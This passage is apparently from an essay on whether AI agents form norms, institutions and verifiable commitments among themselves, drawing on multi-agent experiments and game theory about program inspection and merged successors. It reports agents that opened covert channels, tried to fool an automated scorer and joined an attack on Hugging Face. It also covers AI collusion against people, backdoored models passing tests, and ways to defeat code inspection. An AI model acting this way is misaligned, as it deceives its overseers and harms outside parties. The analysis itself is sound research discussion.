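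These are small experiments with imaginary money, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. They also don't test whether AIs would protect outsiders, because the three weaker agents could at least take something before the king did. But they give some reason to think that good conduct among equal AIs is weak evidence of how one of them would treat a fishing village.

### Laws that AIs write for themselves

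In GovSim the researchers fixed the rules, whereas human cultures create their own institutions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents make laws. After fishing, each of five agents could propose a law, written as a short computer program, that might cap catches, move savings or expel a member. Software tested the law, the agents voted, and any law that passed ran automatically from then on. Rehm ran each version of the experiment five times with each of eight models.

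When there were enough fish for everyone, writing laws seemed to help. The group lasted twelve rounds with nobody starving in 75 percent of runs with laws, compared with 52.5 percent without them, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the group's five members, laws made almost no difference. One run in 40 succeeded with laws, and none succeeded without them.

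The agents often proposed a law that would have saved the other members by expelling one, then voted it down. When the test of the law showed who would be expelled, such laws passed 1.6 percent of the time. Loyalty may not fully explain this, because votes also depended on when the expulsion would happen. When Rehm changed only the timing in one law, agents approved it 8 percent of the time if the preview showed that a particular member would leave at once, and 55 percent if the expulsion would come in some later crisis. The difference remained when agents read the full program, although most could describe the expulsion in their own words.

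In another test, Rehm asked agents to vote on their own removal and added one sentence to the ballot, such as a reminder of a duty to the community. Approval ranged from 2.5 to 91 percent depending on the sentence. A firmly held norm about self-sacrifice would hardly shift that much after one sentence, so the agents probably weren't acting on one. People are sensitive to wording too, but a council would be dangerous if its members would keep a treaty under one wording and break it under another.

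Extended reasoning didn't make the agents gentler. With it switched on, 11 of 40 groups avoided starvation in the shrinking lake, all by reducing their membership. When Rehm instead gave each group a store of 100 units to share, 11 groups also avoided starvation, and 10 of them kept all five members. The agents, like human rivals, found it easier to treat each other well when they had something to spare.

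### Reputation and shared conventions

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether AIs could build up norms over time. Twelve agents, all copies of one model, played a game in which one agent gives some of its resources to another and the receiver gets twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from giving only through its reputation. Each giver saw a little of how the receiver and earlier partners had behaved. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and this continued for ten generations.

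In three of five runs, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous. Groups of GPT-4o became slightly less generous in all five, and several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash improved and then crashed. Small early differences seemed to matter a lot. The Claude groups that succeeded gave away 50 to 54 percent in the first generation, and the two that failed gave 44 and 47 percent. When Vallinder and Hughes let agents spend resources to punish others, the Claude agents rarely did and grew richer, while the Gemini agents punished in about one encounter in seven and grew poorer.

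A norm can also be an arbitrary convention, like driving on the left. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents meet in random pairs and choose a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained points for a match, lost points for a mismatch, and could remember only its last five meetings. Nobody told the agents they belonged to a group, yet with most models the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. This shows that AIs can coordinate when they have no reason to prefer different letters, which is easier than dividing a valley that two of them want.

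Groups sometimes favoured a letter that their members did not favour individually. When the only choices were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory picked each about half the time, but groups of these agents tended to settle on M. Examining a single agent would not have revealed this. Similarly, Lattice, Factor and Pulse might each seem indifferent to a practice that harms people, yet gradually adopt it as a group.

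Such conventions can also be fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always chose the other letter, to see how many it took to convert the rest. It took 2 percent of the group for one model, or about one agent in a population of 48, and 67 percent for another. If a norm of leaving people alone rested on convention, its survival could depend on which model the agents ran on.

### Whether models have values of their own

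These experiments record how models behave in a game, which may differ from their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure preferences more directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

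The researchers looked for circular preferences, in which a model prefers a parrot to a kitten, a kitten to a puppy and a puppy to a parrot. Random answers would be circular for 25 percent of such trios, but the largest models' answers were circular for fewer than 1 percent. The researchers then gave each outcome an average score and a spread, to allow for inconsistent answers, and found that these scores fit larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. They conclude that large models have coherent values and that some of these are alarming, because in some cases a model valued itself above humans.

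Such a ranking would make an AI easier to bargain with, because its rivals could learn which trades it would accept. But it wouldn't make the AI kind, since Lattice's preferences are perfectly coherent if it ranks every outcome by the amount of crystal in it.

The answers are also doubtful evidence of final aims. The models chose between sentences with nothing at stake, and a model that had learned to write like a consistent person would give consistent answers however it later acted. The method can also hide inconsistency. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the option labelled A would appear indifferent. They partly address this by showing that larger models gave steadier answers across different forms of the same question. But a single sentence changed the votes in Rehm's experiment, and averaging over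 many wordings would hide that effect.

### When members think alike

Learning from similar text hasn't made different companies' models behave alike. Groups of Claude agents and groups of GPT-4o agents moved in opposite directions in the giving game, and even GPT-4o and GPT-5, from the same company, behaved very differently as king. But Vallinder and Hughes, Ashery and colleagues, and Borah all filled each group with copies of one model, so their results don't show how a Claude agent would get on with a GPT agent. A council with members from rival companies would mix different models.

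Models could still become more alike as companies copy each other's methods, and this would partly help the council. Lattice and Factor would interpret "settlement" in a treaty the same way, and each could predict which breaches the other would treat as serious.

Thinking alike would also make AIs worse at checking each other. Suppose three AIs audit a treaty and each has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a certain kind of cheating. All three would overlook it one time in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but one time in ten if they thought identically. People outside the council would lose more than its members, because a blind spot about human welfare would not harm the members. AIs that understand one another well could also conspire more easily. Vallinder and Hughes end with the open question of how to build agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to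 collude against people.

### Human institutions or their own

Enhanced humans would start out subject to human institutions. Long before Ana held a third of the world's power, a court could have fined or jailed her, and her neighbours could have refused to speak to her. Most enhanced people would never reach her position, so these penalties would keep working on them.

The same penalties don't suit AIs well. A fine deters Factor only if it wants money, and locking up one computer does little if copies of Factor run on a hundred others. People could instead cut off a lawbreaking AI's electricity or computing power, as long as they control the power stations and data centres.

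AIs might prefer norms of their own even if nobody forced them to choose. The agents that Ashery and colleagues studied formed conventions without a human suggesting any, and the ones in Rehm's game passed laws written as computer code. AIs' rules may also become hard for people to follow. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent in the giving game used a formula that weighted the last gifts of three earlier players at 76, 19 and 5 percent, added a fixed amount, applied a penalty for meanness and changed slightly every seven rounds. A body of law that millions of AIs had revised for a year, rather than over ten short games, could be far more complicated, and a villager who wanted to know whether it protected her bay would have to ask an AI.

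Levine and colleagues hope to keep AIs tied to human agreements by making them consider everyone a decision affects. Their measure, which multiplies the parties' gains, would then strongly protect outsiders. A treaty that gave three council members 30 units each and the villagers nothing would score zero. Almost any treaty that gave the villagers something would score higher, including one that gave the members 29, 29 and 28 units and the villagers 4.

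But the villagers affect the product only if the AI counts them as a party. History has precedents for leaving people out. In 1884 and 1885, European governments met in Berlin to set rules for claiming land in Africa and invited no African rulers. An AI trained on human history would learn about both that conference and the Antarctic Treaty.

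## Binding promises and mutual inspection between artificial agents

The Antarctic Treaty lets the governments that run it inspect each other's stations and ships at any time. Inspectors can search for weapons, but they cannot check the intentions of the officials who signed the treaty. An AI's intentions must be somewhere in its code and the numbers it runs on, so artificial agents might be able to check each other's. They would then have an answer to the commitment problem that no human council has had.

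### How people make promises believable

People who can't read each other's minds need other reasons to trust a promise. If Bo breaks his word to Ana, Chen will hear of it and trust him less. Witnesses stop Bo from denying he made the promise. A deposit or a penalty makes breaking the promise expensive.

These methods work badly when the stakes are very large. In the earlier example of Ana's growing fleet, breaking an even split would gain her 100 units, a full year of the world's output. To make her promise believable, she would have to leave a deposit worth more than that with Chen. Chen would also have to be strong enough to keep it from her after she had beaten Bo, and honest enough to return it if she kept the peace.

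### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which the players submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the other before acting. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the simplest example to a 1984 paper.

Lattice and Factor must each decide once whether to sabotage the other's machines. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses payoffs that fit this case. If both hold back, each gets 2 points, and if both sabotage, each gets 1. If only one sabotages, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Sabotage earns an extra point whatever the other side does, so without inspection both sabotage and each gets 1.

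Now suppose each side submits a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and sabotages otherwise. When both submit this program, the programs match and each side gets 2. If Factor submits anything else, Lattice's program will detect the difference and sabotage. Factor then gets 1 if its new program also sabotages and 0 if it doesn't, so it has no reason to change, and neither does Lattice. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. No court has to enforce the bargain, because Factor can read the punishment in Lattice's code before it chooses.

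Inspection makes this peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always sabotage each other are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to refrain.

The device is also fragile. Critch points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Lattice and Factor could draft one program together and both run it, as governments sign the same text, but if Factor later corrected a spelling mistake in its copy, Lattice would attack. If Pulse arrived with a differently worded program that had the same effect, both others would treat Pulse as an enemy.

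Another approach is for a program to cooperate with any program similar enough to itself. Two programs can then cooperate even if they differ by a corrected spelling mistake, but an equally small edit can turn "hold back" into "sabotage". The measure of similarity therefore has to reflect what a program does, not how much of its text matches.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász and colleagues (2014) solve this by having programs prove things about each other, as does Critch. Lattice's program searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that Factor's program will refrain from sabotaging it. If it finds one, it refrains too, and otherwise it sabotages. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it never refrains when the other program is going to sabotage it.

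Lattice's program holds back only if it can prove that Factor's will, and Factor's holds back only if it can prove that Lattice's will. Despite this circularity, both searches for a proof succeed, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a proof system can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself.

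Here the statement is "both programs hold back". The proof system can establish from the two programs' code that if this statement had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and hold back, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and hold back. Critch showed that this still works when the programs can search only a limited number of proofs, provided the limit is high enough. The two programs can differ in their wording and comments, because each examines what the other will do.

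What a program does by default, when it finds no proof, matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues studied a trusting program that holds back unless it can prove that the other side will sabotage. They matched it against the suspicious program described above, with the same limit on the length of proofs. The two programs are mirror images, so any proof available to one has a counterpart available to the other, and they must act in opposite ways. The suspicious program never holds back against a saboteur, so it must be the one that sabotages, and it gets 3 points while the trusting program gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result with software that verifies proofs. It settled a question that Critch and others had left open in 2022.

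Searching every possible proof isn't practical. With an alphabet of only ten symbols, there are 10^100 strings a hundred symbols long, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Factor would probably have to write the proof itself and give it to Lattice to check, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

### One successor for two rivals

Lattice and Factor could go further and build a single successor to replace them both, designed to serve a weighted mix of their aims. They would give it everything they owned and shut themselves down, so neither could later attack the other. With equal weights, the successor would score each plan by averaging its value to Lattice and its value to Factor, and carry out the plan with the highest score.

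Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that giving each party's values a fixed weight can be inefficient when the parties have different beliefs. He calls a policy efficient if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

His example uses a cake, but an asteroid works equally well. The successor can give the whole asteroid to Lattice's projects or to Factor's, or split it between them. Each party values half the asteroid at 20 and all of it at 30. Lattice is 90 percent sure that the successor's first picture of the asteroid will have a red tint, while Factor is 90 percent sure that the tint will be green. The colour does not affect the asteroid's value.

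With fixed equal weights, the successor always splits the asteroid, because the split scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, while giving all of it to one side scores only 0.5 × 30 = 15. Each party gets 20, but both would prefer a bet in which Lattice gets the whole asteroid if the picture is red and Factor gets it if the picture is green. Each thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning 30, so each expects 27. Critch shows that any fixed weights would leave at least one of them expecting less than 27.

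An efficient successor settles such bets by changing its weights. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given the observation. If the picture is red, Lattice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Factor's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one. The successor now gives Lattice the whole asteroid, because that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it still scores 20. If they disagree as strongly about the next picture and Lattice is right again, the ratio becomes 81 to one, which gives Lattice almost 99 percent of the weight.

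Each party accepts the rule because it expects its own predictions to come true, and neither has to believe that good forecasters deserve more. At least one of them will be disappointed. If they have the same beliefs, the weights never change. Critch also assumes that each knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Factor expects green because it has seen a survey that Lattice hasn't, Lattice would do better to ask for the survey than to bet. Very capable AIs that shared their evidence might rarely disagree this much.

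Efficiency also doesn't determine the starting weights, since a successor that served only Lattice would be efficient too. The two would have to bargain over the weights, and each would want at least as much as it could get without a deal. Critch warns that this gives both a reason to exaggerate what they could get alone. Parties that merge therefore still face the problem of private information, but they have to solve it only once.

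Critch had human parties in mind, such as two nations that share a powerful AI or a couple who share a household robot. Ana and Bo could also commission a machine to divide the world between them, but they would still be there afterwards, and their followers might help the loser of a bet seize the machine. Lattice and Factor could remove this danger by shutting down, but each would first have to be certain that the successor had the agreed weights.

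### Whether the code on show is the code running

If Factor can show Lattice one program and run another, all these devices fail and the two would go back to sabotaging each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each side can always change what its program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are those that were stable without inspection.

But Lattice's checks don't have to be perfect. If Lattice has a probability q of discovering a switch in time to respond, Factor can expect 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q points from cheating. Factor gets 2 points by being honest, so checks that catch at least half of all switches are enough. The required detection rate rises with the reward for cheating. If a successful surprise were worth 10 points because it eliminated Lattice for good, the checks would have to catch eight out of nine switches.

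To reach that standard, Lattice would have to inspect Factor's chips and wiring as well as its code, using instruments that Factor hadn't tampered with. Building a data centre together might make this feasible. But Factor could have a second data centre under a mountain, where a copy of itself that never signed anything was building weapons. Lattice can't learn about other programs by proving how one program behaves, and a good search for hidden copies would have to cover the whole planet. This problem doesn't arise with Ana, who can't copy herself, although she may have secret allies.

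Factor could also be honest today and rewrite itself next year. Tennenholtz's programs can't do this, because the players fix them before the game starts, but a council has to last. The members could agree not to change their code until the others have checked the change. Each would then have a veto over the others' improvements, so Factor might have to wait for Lattice's permission to repair a fault in its own defences.

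The hardest obstacle may be that today's AIs are very different from a program a few lines long. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training. If Lattice had all of Factor's numbers, it could calculate Factor's response to any particular input, but it would not know what Factor wanted. It could run a copy of Factor in thousands of simulated crises, but Duclaux and colleagues note that such tests deter bad behaviour only if the agent can't tell them from the real situation. The model that Betley and colleagues trained to misbehave only when it saw a certain phrase would have passed nearly all of these tests.

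Lattice and Factor might get around this by leaving their decisions to short programs that both can read. But a readable program binds Factor only if Factor can act only through it. If Factor also controls a fleet that doesn't take orders from the program, Lattice can't predict what the fleet will do by reading the program.

### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use this kind of transparency. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. After the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88 percent of the strategies. It still got 84 percent right when they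 replaced all names with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

The model read the programs well, but its judgments fell well short of proof. A treaty partner that misjudged one program in eight would be worrying, although newer models would probably do better. The task was also easier than judging a rival, because the opponent never varied and nobody had written the strategies to mislead the model.

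Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other and could read each other's code. After each round, each agent saw its opponent's program and could rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. The agents told to avoid deception relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main users of direct imitation.

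Those results are encouraging for peace between agents that can read each other's plans. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation, even though they were transparent to each other.

Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency in simulations that used a library of programs instead of language models. As programs learned more about their opponents, more cooperation became stable. More cooperation also survived in a model of evolution in which successful programs spread.

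In both studies, the researchers' own software ran the programs that the players submitted, so a player couldn't show one program and run another. Lattice and Factor would have nobody to run their programs for them, so they would face a problem that the studies leave out.

### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents have already cooperated on a large scale without any such proofs. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, and the agents were mainly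 trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Some agents took part in experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left to work, because they had less to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it, but backed out because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

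The agents also made rules, such as letting one agent pause or veto an action. One agent wanted to take over a job from a colleague that had stopped responding. It announced a countdown so that others could object, and went ahead only when nobody did. Another agent invited vetoes on a riskier plan but waited only about 40 seconds for them.

Late in the period METR studied, the agents began to worry about impersonation, and some started to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not who the sender had been before its first signed message or whether the sender was sincere. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

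All this is weak evidence about how Lattice would treat Factor, because the agents weren't rivals. OpenAI reports that only two of its models were involved and that one, an internal research model, was responsible for most of the activity. The agents had similar tasks and believed they faced the same scorer, so a way to fool it would help them all. They resembled the ten clones who all want fewer diseases. Lattice, by contrast, gains nothing when Factor's table of factors gets longer.

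Their training had also taught them to work together, since OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool. OpenAI found that some models had occasionally improvised other channels during training, and that training had reinforced this. Better evidence about rivals would come from agents that were built by different companies, had no training in working together, and were competing for a prize only one could win.

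The incident is more informative about outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they expected it to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". The details are less certain than the overall picture because METR had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the records.

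### Proof that people cannot give

If AIs overcome the obstacles to inspection, peace among them could be firmer than any peace between Ana and Bo. But it wouldn't protect a fisherman, who has no source code to show. An AI that holds back only when it can prove that the other side will do the same couldn't prove this about him, so under its rule it would treat him as an enemy, however peaceful he is. Ana would have the same problem, since enhancement wouldn't make her brain readable. Mutual inspection is therefore one way that AIs could form the coalition without humans that Yudkowsky predicted.

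People could try to offer something similar by putting their weapons under the control of a program that AIs could read. Duclaux and colleagues count company bylaws and national constitutions as programs in this sense. But officials can ignore a constitution, and engineers can disconnect a computer from the weapons it controls, so an AI would still have to predict what those people would do.

A merger doesn't protect outsiders either, unless one of the parties cares about them. If Lattice and Factor combine their aims, the successor would pursue crystals and factors. Even if a third party cares about people, Critch's rule can reduce their protection. Suppose this party starts with a third of the weight and assigns a 10 percent chance to an event that the other two consider 90 percent likely. If the event happens, the caring party's weight falls to about 5 percent, and the fisherman's interests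 count for correspondingly less. The party could insist on a fixed guarantee for people instead, but it would have to give up bets that it expected to win.

Binding promises could also protect outsiders well if a council's terms covered them. If the council's members were AIs that could prove they would keep a treaty that let the village keep its bay, the village would not need Chen's ships to defend it.

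The same methods would make threats more believable. Pulse could show the others a program that will burn the outsiders' granaries unless a member who cares about the outsiders pays. That member could show a program that never pays. If Pulse reads this program before fixing its own, it has no reason to make the threat. If the member reads Pulse's program first, paying may be its best choice. If each fixes its program before reading the other's, Pulse's program will burn the granaries.
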